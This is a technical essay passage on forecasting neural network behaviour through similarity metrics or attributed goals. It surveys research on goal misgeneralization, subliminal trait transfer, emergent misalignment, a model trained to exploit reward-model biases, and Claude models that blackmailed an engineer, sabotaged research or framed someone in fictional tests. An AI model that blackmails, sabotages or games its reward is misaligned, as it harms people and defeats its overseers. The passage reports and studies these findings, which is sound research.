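where $L$ is the error and $H$ describes how the average training error curves as the parameters change. If $H$ is replaced by the identity matrix, what remains is the tangent kernel multiplied by two error terms.

The formula assumes that training has reached a point where the error curves upwards in every direction. This is usually false for neural networks, and it is false for network A. Raising the coin's share of its output, $pq$, and lowering the exit's share, $rs$, by the same amount leaves every recorded output unchanged. The error is therefore flat in the direction that separates the coin from the exit, so $H$ has no inverse. Researchers adjust $H$ to give it one, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that the usual adjustments change what the formula measures.

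Removing one example at a time can also miss the combined effect of a group of examples. If network A is retrained from the same start without one of its twenty recorded episodes, it still outputs $+0.6$ in the new episode, because it learns the same thing from the other nineteen. By this standard no single episode had any influence, even though the twenty together cause the network to go right.

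Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on GPT-2-type language models, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, by controlling the training data. They trained one model on a large body of text and another on the same text without the sentences that had a certain grammatical feature, and checked that only the first had learned the feature. One feature was the pattern that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars". They then tested whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences, and did the same for facts, such as the capital of Poland. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the feature or fact itself. How often they did varied with the subject, the model size and the approximation to $H$.

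Results on larger models are also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another study, a simple word-matching search was better at finding texts that stated a given fact.

Flaws in the method may not explain all of these failures. When other researchers removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text, the model still learned the construction from related ones. So an example can affect a prediction without resembling it in the way a person would expect. Checking such claims by retraining takes a lot of computing, about 5,700 GPU-hours for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar.

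The approximations also bring back the choice of metric, which the network was supposed to make unnecessary. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three approximations, each of which amounts to a different metric on the same gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a model's training data.

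### When number lists turn out to resemble questions about animals

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning, which shows how far a network's metric can be from a human one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A language model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any reply that isn't purely numbers in the requested format. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains only on the remaining lists, without seeing the instruction. Afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

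*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats, using the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. The figure was 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference, and 91.1% for one trained on numbers from the teacher that preferred cats.

Someone judging similarity by content would have forecast about 3%, because number lists seem unrelated to favourite animals. Making the data more like ordinary language did not help either. When the teacher answered medical questions instead, the student's rate was only 34.3%.

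A simpler experiment, also from Cloud and colleagues, helps explain the effect. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits. It also has some extra outputs that play no part in its training. A student network starts from the teacher's initial parameters and learns only to copy those extra outputs, on images of random noise. In the version by Li, Ying and colleagues, the student recognised 75.16% of real digits, although it had never trained on one. A student with different starting parameters recognised 9.52%, about what guessing would give.

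The algebra is short if each network takes a single small step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the error on digits at the shared starting point, so that the teacher moves by $-\alpha g$. Let $J$ hold the gradients of the extra outputs on a noise image. The teacher's extra outputs then differ from the student's by about $-\alpha Jg$, and a training step that reduces this difference moves the student by $-\eta\alpha J^{\top}Jg$. The student's error on digits therefore changes by about

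$$g\cdot(-\eta\alpha J^{\top}Jg)=-\eta\alpha\,\lVert Jg\rVert^2\le 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so copying the teacher on noise cannot make the student worse at digits, and will usually make it better. If the student starts from a different point than the teacher, the difference between their outputs also reflects the difference between their starting points, and the result is no longer a squared length. The argument is only approximate over a full training run. Li, Ying and colleagues found that individual steps helped weakly and unevenly, but their effects accumulated.

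Even when teacher and student share a starting model, how much of a trait passes between them depends on which changes training can make to the student. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. When training could change all the parameters, the student named the cat 3% of the time. When training was limited to a rank-1 adapter, which allows only a very restricted change to each layer, the figure was 87%. Feng and colleagues suspect that such restrictions favour simpler solutions, and that the hidden preference is one of them. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), preferences did transfer when all the parameters could change, but the teachers got them from a direct intervention on their internal states instead of an instruction.

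The need for a shared starting model also has exceptions. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits can pass between different models when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects. The resulting data may contain faint traces of the preference in its wording, which would help explain the transfer. But Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

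Looking inside a model has produced one real forecast here. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average change that the teacher's instruction made to its activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. They then added this change to the activations of the original model, running without the instruction. For each of 16 animals, they recorded how often this made the model express a preference for that animal, and compared that rate with what students later learned from number lists.

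In Qwen2.5, the two were strongly correlated (0.752). The intervention never worked for four animals, and no student acquired a preference for any of them. The peacock was an exception, because the intervention worked well but the student learned the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

This forecast was useful because the student did not exist yet, so nobody could query it. But Blank and colleagues already knew which preference to look for. A developer worried about unknown traits in training data would have to guess a trait before testing for it this way.

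### Probing for a goal

People who attribute goals to a network can also look inside it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. If a probe can predict the exit's location from the agent's activations alone, those activations carry information about the exit.

A probe trained on the recorded episodes to report which side the agent's goal is on would have the same problem as the forecaster, since it could score perfectly by tracking either object. Researchers could train a separate probe for each object on episodes that keep the two apart, but both probes might succeed, since a network can represent things it does not pursue.

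*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combined probes with tests of behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, text maps of grids from 7 to 15 squares wide and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

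One of the behavioural tests closely resembles the example of the coin and the exit. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. That behaviour fits both "reach the goal square" and "collect the key and reach the goal square". When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It seems to have had some attraction to keys that its instructions did not mention, perhaps because collecting keys leads to progress in so many games.

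The researchers also used probes to reconstruct the agent's internal representation of the grid. On grids 11 squares wide, the better probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly, and a simpler linear probe identified 39.1%. The better probe's top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this map reconstructed from the probe, which suggests that the agent was often pursuing the goal with a slightly wrong idea of where things were. Some of that agreement must be chance, since on an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. On most grids, the real layout predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did.

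Another probe predicted the agent's planned moves from the model's activations. Using activations from just after the model finished reasoning, it predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. It predicted the first five moves all correctly at most about 7% of the time, though guessing would almost never do so.

These results are good evidence that the network represents its surroundings and its next steps, but weaker evidence about its goal, because the researchers had put the goal in the instructions and trained the probe to find that square. The map probe had no category for a key, so it could not help explain the behaviour that most needed explaining. It is also unclear whether the agent relies on the information the probes found. Its behaviour did not change when the researchers swapped in activations from a different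 grid at a single layer, in the positions where the probes read them. It changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, and only in certain other positions.

### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that better probes would solve the problem. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse heading for cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a condition makes each goal more specific, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to tell which version an agent has. Probing has this problem as much as observing behaviour does, because a probe learns from labels that somebody chose. A probe trained on the label "cheese" cannot show whether "cheddar" or "food" would have been more accurate.

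They add that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. An observer would then find only the yellow thing in its activations, and would have to look at the mouse's surroundings to connect that with cheese.

Different networks may also pursue the same goal in different ways internally. To illustrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance.

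This experiment is the weakest part of Rajcic and Søgaard's case. Most probes use activations, but this one used raw parameters, which can differ greatly between networks that behave alike. They concede that the type of classifier might explain the failure, though they tried both linear and non-linear ones. Running each network on a few examples of the two tasks would probably have been enough to tell the networks apart. The probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the networks contain no information about their goals.

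The argument about specificity is much stronger, and it applies to the coin. "Get the coin", "get something yellow" and "get something round" all send the agent to the same place in every episode so far, so a probe trained on those episodes with the label "coin" might respond to any of the three. But if someone put a yellow square on one side and a grey disc on the other, the agent would still do something definite. What it did would not depend on which label the observer had chosen, so the argument does not show that there is no fact for a forecaster to get right.

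### How far each reading gets

Researchers have made more progress on measuring similarity than on identifying goals. The tangent kernel has a definite value for a known network and pair of inputs, and researchers don't have to list the relevant features beforehand. No comparable formula gives a network's goal, so they have to propose one and then look for signs of it.

Yet a goal would be more useful to a forecaster than the kernel, if they could find one. The forecaster has to recompute the kernel for every new input, which takes more compute than running the network. If they knew that the agent wants the coin, and also knew what it believed and how competent it was, they could forecast its behavior in many episodes that nobody has specified.

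In network A, an observer can get something just as general by reading the parameters. After training, $pq=0.8$ and $rs=0.2$, so the output is always $0.8c+0.2e$. The observer can therefore work out, without running an episode, that the network will follow the coin whenever the two objects are apart and go to the exit if there is no coin. The probes of GPT-OSS-20B recovered only a blurred map and a likely next move, and the observer still had to watch the agent to find out that it was drawn to useless keys.

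## Testing rival metrics and rival goals in new situations

When researchers removed the locked door from GPT-OSS-20B's grid, two goals that had always led to the same moves began to predict different ones. A forecaster can treat any set of rival metrics or goals in the same way:

1. List the candidates that fit the record.
2. Find a situation where they lead to different predictions.
3. Write down what each candidate predicts before anyone sees the result.
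4. Put the system in that situation, often enough to allow for clumsiness.
5. Report which candidates survived and where the survivors still disagree.

People are most tempted to skip writing down the predictions beforehand. Suppose a metric's left-or-right predictions are no better than coin flips. If someone chooses it in advance, it has a 1 in 32 chance, about 3%, of predicting five outcomes correctly. If someone instead tries twenty such metrics after seeing the outcomes, the chance that at least one fits all five is about 47%. A perfect fit is therefore fairly good evidence for a metric or goal chosen beforehand, but very little evidence for the best of twenty chosen afterwards.

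The predictions should also cover failure, because an agent that misses the coin may be pursuing another goal or may just be unable to find it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes these cases by scoring agents on both the intended goal and its rival, in levels where the two require different behavior. In a game with a piece of cheese and a dish, an agent that misses the cheese but reliably reaches the dish is competent but pursuing the wrong goal.

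Langosco and colleagues use a more formal check in a small grid. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some square with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. One path that led efficiently to the wrong square was about eight million times more probable under the first assumption. When an agent got stuck, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was below 7%. But they infer the goal from the same path that the goal is meant to explain, so the check can show that the agent had a destination without showing that anyone could have predicted which one.

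### One test for both methods

The obvious test for the coin and the exit is to run the new episode. Suppose the clumsy agent that succeeded in 18 of 20 recorded episodes stays equally clumsy. The two metrics below are the same as in the earlier calculations, but their forecasts are a little weaker here because the agent's past moves include mistakes.

| Candidate | Chance of going to the coin |
|---|---|
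| Goal: get the coin | 90% |
| Goal: reach the exit | 10% |
| Metric with weight 1 on the coin and 0.1 on the exit | 88% |
| Metric with weight 0.1 on the coin and 1 on the exit | 12% |

The forecaster should put the coin on the left in half the test episodes, since otherwise "go right whenever they are apart" would also fit. If the agent then goes to the coin in nine of ten episodes, the odds between the two goals shift by a factor of $9^8$, about 43 million, in favour of the coin, and the odds between the two metrics shift by a factor of about 7.6 million. But the test can't distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the metric that favours the coin, because their predictions differ by only two percentage points.

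Suppose a lamp has hung over the coin in every episode so far, including the ten in the test, and nobody put it on the list. The agent may have been following the lamp, or going to whichever side had more objects. The table shows where the agent would go under each rule in three arrangements.

| Rule | Coin and lamp against exit | Coin against lamp and exit | Lamp against coin and exit |
|---|---|---|---|
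| Go to the coin | Coin and lamp | Coin | Coin and exit |
| Go to the exit | Exit | Lamp and exit | Coin and exit |
| Go to the lamp | Coin and lamp | Lamp and exit | Lamp |
| Go to the side with more objects | Coin and lamp | Lamp and exit | Coin and exit |

The ten test episodes all had the arrangement in the first column of results, so they rule out only the exit as the goal. They also leave the choice of metric open. The forecast in those episodes depends on the sum of the weights a metric gives to the coin and the lamp, and the test doesn't show how to divide that sum between them.

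If the forecaster is sure that the agent follows exactly one feature, each new arrangement can put half the remaining candidates on each side, so that the agent's choice rules out half of them. Ten arrangements are then enough for a thousand candidates. But if the agent may follow any rule about combinations of features, its choice in one arrangement implies nothing about its choices in the others. Forty features, each on the left or the right, have about 550 billion arrangements, even if we count mirror images only once. That is too many to test, so the forecaster must still judge which rules are worth considering.

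### Choosing environments to reveal a reward

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study how much an observer can learn about an agent's reward function by choosing the environments the agent acts in. They treat reward functions as equivalent if they differ only in units or by a constant, and they rescale all rewards to run from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. Experiments can then distinguish between reward functions that fit the behaviour observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in other environments.

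Amin and Singh first assume an experimenter who can decide where every action leads. Suppose the agent can be in four places: one with both a coin and an exit, one with only the coin, one with only the exit, and one with neither. The experimenter starts by pairing the places and letting the agent either stay where it is or move to the other place in the pair. The agent values the place it chooses at least as much as the other. Each environment halves the number of candidates, so the experimenter needs two environments to find the best place and two more to find the worst.

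The experimenter then offers gambles. An agent with only the coin can stay there for good, or take a chance of ending up with both objects and otherwise end up with neither. If having both is worth 1, having neither is worth 0, and the coin alone is worth 0.7, the search begins like this:

| Chance of ending up with both | Agent's choice | Value of the coin alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stay | At least 0.5 |
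| 75% | Gamble | At most 0.75 |
| 62.5% | Stay | At least 0.625 |

Six offers are enough to estimate the value to within 0.01. The same six environments can also run a separate search for the value of the exit, so ten environments are enough in total. In general, the number needed grows with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error.

The method needs very few environments. Forty yes-or-no features make about a trillion states, and by the same calculation 86 environments would be enough to measure them all. But the experimenter has to know what the agent would do in every state of each environment, nearly a hundred trillion choices in total. The method also needs some places with only the coin and others with only the exit, so the experimenter still has to separate the two objects, though the method makes this efficient.

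Even this experimenter can't rule out that the agent values all states equally, so Amin and Singh require their method to find the right reward only when the rewards are not all equal.

Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter with less power, who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in the inferred rewards was above 5, even though they picked the best of a thousand or more combinations of maze and inference setting after seeing the errors. After 25 random mazes, the error was 0.97 with the better of two ways of generating them. When a program chose each maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the error reached that level after 16 mazes and was 0.27 after 25.

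*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) pursues a similar idea with multiple tasks and aims to generalise to new ones. Most earlier methods were designed only to copy good behaviour in the environments they were given.

The agents in Amin and Singh's simulation always acted optimally and knew their mazes. A trained agent may not act optimally or know its environment. Bellot and colleagues' results show that even when we know an agent's goal, we may be unable to predict its choice in a changed environment, because the choice also depends on its beliefs about that environment.

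### What game-playing agents did

Before Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, a forecaster could have argued either that the agent would go to the coin or that it would run past it to the end of the level. A level with the coin in the middle looks very similar to a training level overall, which suggests that the agent will run to the end. Under a metric based almost entirely on the coin's position, no training level is a close match. The goal "get the coin" implies that the agent will go to the coin wherever it is, while "go right" implies that it will run past. In the experiment, the agents generally ran past the coin.

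That result left a third feature to test, the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues let agents walk through it. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stayed there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time.

They also examined the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses moves. Its estimates were highest when the agent was beside the wall, and seeing the coin made no discernible difference to them. A forecaster who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

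Reaching a coin is weak evidence that the coin was the agent's goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels drawn from a different set. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

These accidental successes make it more surprising that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels had such a large effect. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about half the time, it would miss the reward in only about 1% of all training levels. A forecaster would have needed the experiment to learn that such a small penalty was enough to change what the agents pursued, because neither a metric nor a list of goals would have shown it.

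A result about one group of agents may not hold for another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour seemed to matter more than shape. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more in their mazes, as earlier research on this type of image-processing network would suggest. A forecaster relying on that research would have wrongly expected the first agent to choose the red line, and generalising from its actual choice would have led to wrong predictions about many of Brown and Young's agents. Predicting the red line would be the same mistake whether the forecaster explained it by giving more weight to shape or by attributing the goal "reach a line" to the agent.

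Brown and Young also tried to predict agents' preferences from their training alone. They expanded their study to 298 agents, some of which had learned to reach one object in a first stage of training and another in a second, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Brown and Young fitted a model with 57 adjustable settings to agents with one stage of training, and it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. They did not use the two-stage results to fit the settings, so this was a real test of the settings. It was a weaker test of the model's design, because they had built the model to explain patterns they had already seen in two-stage agents.

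For some of Langosco and colleagues' other games, people outside the team had proposed the test before the agents existed. In one that Barnett suggested in 2019, an agent uses keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The explanation "collect keys" was therefore not just invented to fit the result. It is still imprecise, since the agent also visited chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* counts the keys in the agent's inventory because the rival goal is hard to define. Its test levels have at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably putting too much weight on keys.

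### Which training data will help?

Developers use similarity to choose training data, for example by looking for data that resembles charts when they want a model to read charts. Qi, He and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *DATAPROPHET* using InternVL3-2B, a model that answers questions about images. They used 14 datasets, two for each of seven kinds of task. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 20,000 examples from each dataset and tested every copy on all 14.

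Reading text on a screen seems closer to reading a chart than to judging where objects are in space. But after training on ScreenQA, a dataset of questions about screenshots, the model improved more on the spatial tests:

| Test | Kind of task | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Charts | 5.61% |
| Chart2Text | Charts | 6.13% |
| CLEVR-Relation | Spatial | 7.96% |
| Open-Spatial | Spatial | 12.86% |

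Attributing a goal would not have helped much, because "answer the question correctly" fits all 14 datasets. That goal gives a reason to expect some improvement on every dataset, but no way to tell which will improve most.

Similarity had some predictive value, since the largest gains were on tests from the same dataset as the training data. But gains across datasets also depended on which dataset was used for training. Training on Open-Spatial improved results on DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, by 15.92%, while training on DocVQA improved results on Open-Spatial by 26.14%. An ordinary similarity metric gives two datasets the same score in either order, so it can't explain this difference by itself.

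To forecast how much training on dataset $s$ will help with test $t$, Qi and colleagues multiply several factors:

$$M(s\to t)=\frac{Q\cdot A\cdot I\cdot D(s)\cdot \mathrm{PPL}(s)}{\mathrm{PPL}(t)}.$$

$Q$, $A$ and $I$ are the similarities of the questions, answers and images, measured with the model's own encoders. $D(s)$ measures how diverse the training questions are. PPL is perplexity, which is higher when the original model assigns lower probability to the correct answers. The score is therefore higher for difficult training data and easy tests, and it can differ between the two directions.

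The formula's rankings agreed closely with the real ones, and the average Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.86. This statistic runs from −1 to 1, and 0.86 means that about 93% of pairs were in the right order, ignoring ties. Without perplexity, $\tau$ fell to 0.487, or about 74% of pairs. Removing image similarity reduced it to 0.625, and removing question or answer similarity reduced it less. So similarity helps, but a forecaster also needs to know how hard the data is for the model.

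The figure of 0.86 is probably too optimistic for new datasets. Qi and colleagues also tried other factors, including answer length and the model's familiarity with the images, and dropped those that did not improve the fit. They judged the final formula on the same 14 datasets, so some of its success may come from choosing factors that happened to suit those datasets.

In a better check, Qi and colleagues used the formula to choose data for a different model (Qwen2.5VL-3B) and a different kind of training (reinforcement learning). The average test score was 59.5, compared with 58.3 when each dataset contributed equally. This suggests the formula captures something general, though the gain is small and the tests came from the same 14 datasets.

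### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it behave badly much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. Training on secure code, or on insecure code that the researchers framed as educational, did not have this effect.

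A forecaster judging similarity by subject matter would have expected more insecure code and little change in other conversations. Someone who thought the model had acquired a goal of harming its users could have predicted both the wider change and the different result for educational examples. Those examples also contain insecure code, so a metric based only on the code wouldn't predict the difference. But the researchers discovered the effect by accident, so it isn't a successful prediction for any account proposed afterwards.

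In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) discuss the idea that training strengthens a toxic persona the model learned from human writing. They also cite evidence that training can make a model harmful in general more easily than harmful on only one subject. Both ideas help explain why the harmful behaviour spreads, but neither is enough on its own to predict which questions will get the worst answers.

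In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how harmful a model's answers would be after fine-tuning, using a similarity metric taken from the model before fine-tuning. They ran the original model on the training prompts, averaged its activations, and measured how far its activations for each of 822 other prompts were from that average. A second model then scored how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers to those prompts were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. For models without the fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

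This is good evidence that similarity can predict the effect if the metric comes from the network rather than from the subject matter, but it is less precise than the correlation suggests. The researchers chose which layer of the network to report after seeing which gave the best correlation, though many other layers also showed the pattern. They also averaged the harm scores within groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out differences between individual prompts. For three of the four training datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, so open-endedness may account for part of the pattern.

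The distance predicted harm poorly for reworded prompts and prompts with added random tokens, with correlations from −0.23 to +0.07. A direction in the original model's activations, fitted to the fine-tuned model's harm scores, predicted harm better. Its correlations were 0.33 to 0.42 for reworded prompts and 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens. The test questions were not among the 822 prompts used in the fitting, so the test was fair. But this method requires fine-tuning a model and scoring its answers first, whereas the distance can be computed beforehand.

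Li, Dai and colleagues also tested whether a general "evil persona" could explain the effect. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models when instructed to be evil and when shown eight examples of evil answers. They reasoned that if fine-tuning simply switched on a persona, harm should depend on distance similarly in all three cases. The table gives the correlation between harm and distance from the insecure code.

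| Model | Fine-tuned | Told to be evil | Shown eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

The results count against the simplest version of the persona account, but less strongly for Olmo, where the instruction produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning. The test also doesn't exclude every persona account, because a persona strengthened by training might differ from one that a model adopts on request.

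The format of the training data also mattered. When the researchers kept the content but changed its format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. Someone who assumed only that the data taught a goal of causing harm would have had no reason to expect this drop.

Zhang and colleagues also found that some questions were much more affected than others. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores on questions not used in the fitting. This agrees with the finding that the original model's representations matter, but at least half of the variation remains unexplained.

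An unlisted feature can mislead researchers here too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. Researchers could easily have concluded that the model had returned to a good goal and now held it more firmly.

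But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Their original comparison had changed both the safety of the advice and the length of the answers, just as the lamp had also moved in the first test with the coin.

### Biases and dilemmas held out of training

In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective by training it to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. They then tested it on biases they had held out of that training. If the held-out biases have little in common with the trained ones, a forecaster comparing the tasks would expect little transfer. A forecaster who attributes to the model the goal "do whatever the reward model scores highly" would expect it to exploit the held-out biases too, if it knows about them.

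*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) cites this work as a case in which training on some of a character's traits brought out the rest. The goal could explain this result, but so could similarity. The model had also trained on documents that described the biases, so a metric could count two biases as similar because the documents linked them to the same reward model.

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it still misbehaved in such tests.

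| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

If similarity is measured by situation, the similar dilemmas should have helped most, because in both training and test the AI itself had to decide whether to do something wrong. In the advice conversations, a user had the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. Yet training on the advice achieved the same result as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Someone who expected training to teach general values could have predicted that the advice would transfer, but probably not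 that it would take so little text.

The difference was clearer in separate automated audits, where training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included similar dilemmas, hardly ever used blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

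Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data. The best version's misbehaviour rate is partly a result of choosing among them, so it is likely to be lower than it would be in a fresh test. The audits cover a wider range of behaviour and give a better idea of whether the improvement is general.

The advice format alone barely lowered the misbehaviour rate. To make the data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, close to the original 22%. This suggests that the content of the answers was the main cause. But rewriting may also change an answer's length or style, and Rao and colleagues' experience shows why researchers should check for such differences before concluding that a model has learned the reasons.

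Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though nothing else about the dilemma had changed. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that under another name the model relies less on its safety training and more on what it learned about AIs from fiction. They tested this by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. That supports their explanation, but they are unsure which features of the stories are necessary and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

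## Translating a goal into a similarity metric and back

The test in which the agent went to the coin nine times out of ten couldn't distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the metric that favours the coin, because their forecasts differed by only two percentage points. If every goal had a matching metric and vice versa, choosing between the two methods would be a matter of taste. Such a match always exists for a fixed list of forecasts. It is harder to tell whether the match still holds after new evidence, and whether anyone could find it without already knowing what the agent will do.

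### Weights as odds

Suppose a forecaster thinks the agent wants either the coin or the exit and never misses. With the coin on the right and the exit on the left, the forecast is the average move, $P(\text{coin})-P(\text{exit})$. If the odds for the coin are $o$ to 1, this equals $(o-1)/(o+1)$. The similarity forecast for the same episode was

$$\tanh\!\big(2(w_c-w_e)\big)=\frac{e^{4(w_c-w_e)}-1}{e^{4(w_c-w_e)}+1},$$

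so the two methods agree exactly when $o=e^{4(w_c-w_e)}$.

| Weight on coin | Weight on exit | Forecast | Matching odds, coin to exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | +0.947 | 37 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.762 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.947 | 1 to 37 |

A forecaster who finds it natural to weight the coin ten times as heavily as the exit is implicitly giving odds of 37 to 1 that the coin is the goal, which looks like a much bolder choice.

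The match so far covers only the new episode. In the recorded ones the metric forecasts ±0.976, while an agent that never misses would give ±1. A little clumsiness fixes this. If the agent goes the wrong way 1.2% of the time and the odds are

$$o=\frac{\sinh(4w_c)}{\sinh(4w_e)},$$

which comes to about 66 to 1 for weights of 1 and 0.1, the two forecasters agree in all four possible arrangements of the coin and the exit.

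The two forecasters stop agreeing as soon as they learn from a new episode. Suppose one uses the metric that favours the exit, the other holds the matching odds of 66 to 1 that the agent wants the exit, and both have seen twenty recorded episodes. The agent then meets the new episode and goes to the coin. That move is about 81 times as likely if the agent wants the coin as if it wants the exit, so the goal forecaster's odds shift to 81 to 66 in favour of the coin, and its forecast for a repeat of the episode moves from −0.95 to +0.10. The metric forecaster adds one more case to its average and gets −0.70. Its forecast takes seven such episodes to turn positive. With 2,000 recorded episodes instead of twenty, it would take 653, even though the extra recorded episodes give no evidence about which object the agent is after.

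A forecaster who also relearned the metric, as in Argenziano and Gilboa's model, would change their mind sooner. But the weights would then serve the same purpose as the odds, and the fixed metric translated the goal forecaster's view only as it stood at one particular time.

### Building a kernel out of goals

The general recipe doesn't depend on coins. For each candidate goal $g$, let $f_g(x)$ be the move that the goal prescribes in situation $x$, with $+1$ for right and $-1$ for left. Then define

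$$k(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[f_g(x)\,f_g(x')\big],$$

where the average runs over the goals, weighted by their prior. The product is $+1$ when a goal prescribes the same move in both situations and $-1$ when it prescribes different ones. So two situations are alike to the extent that the candidate goals agree about what to do in both.

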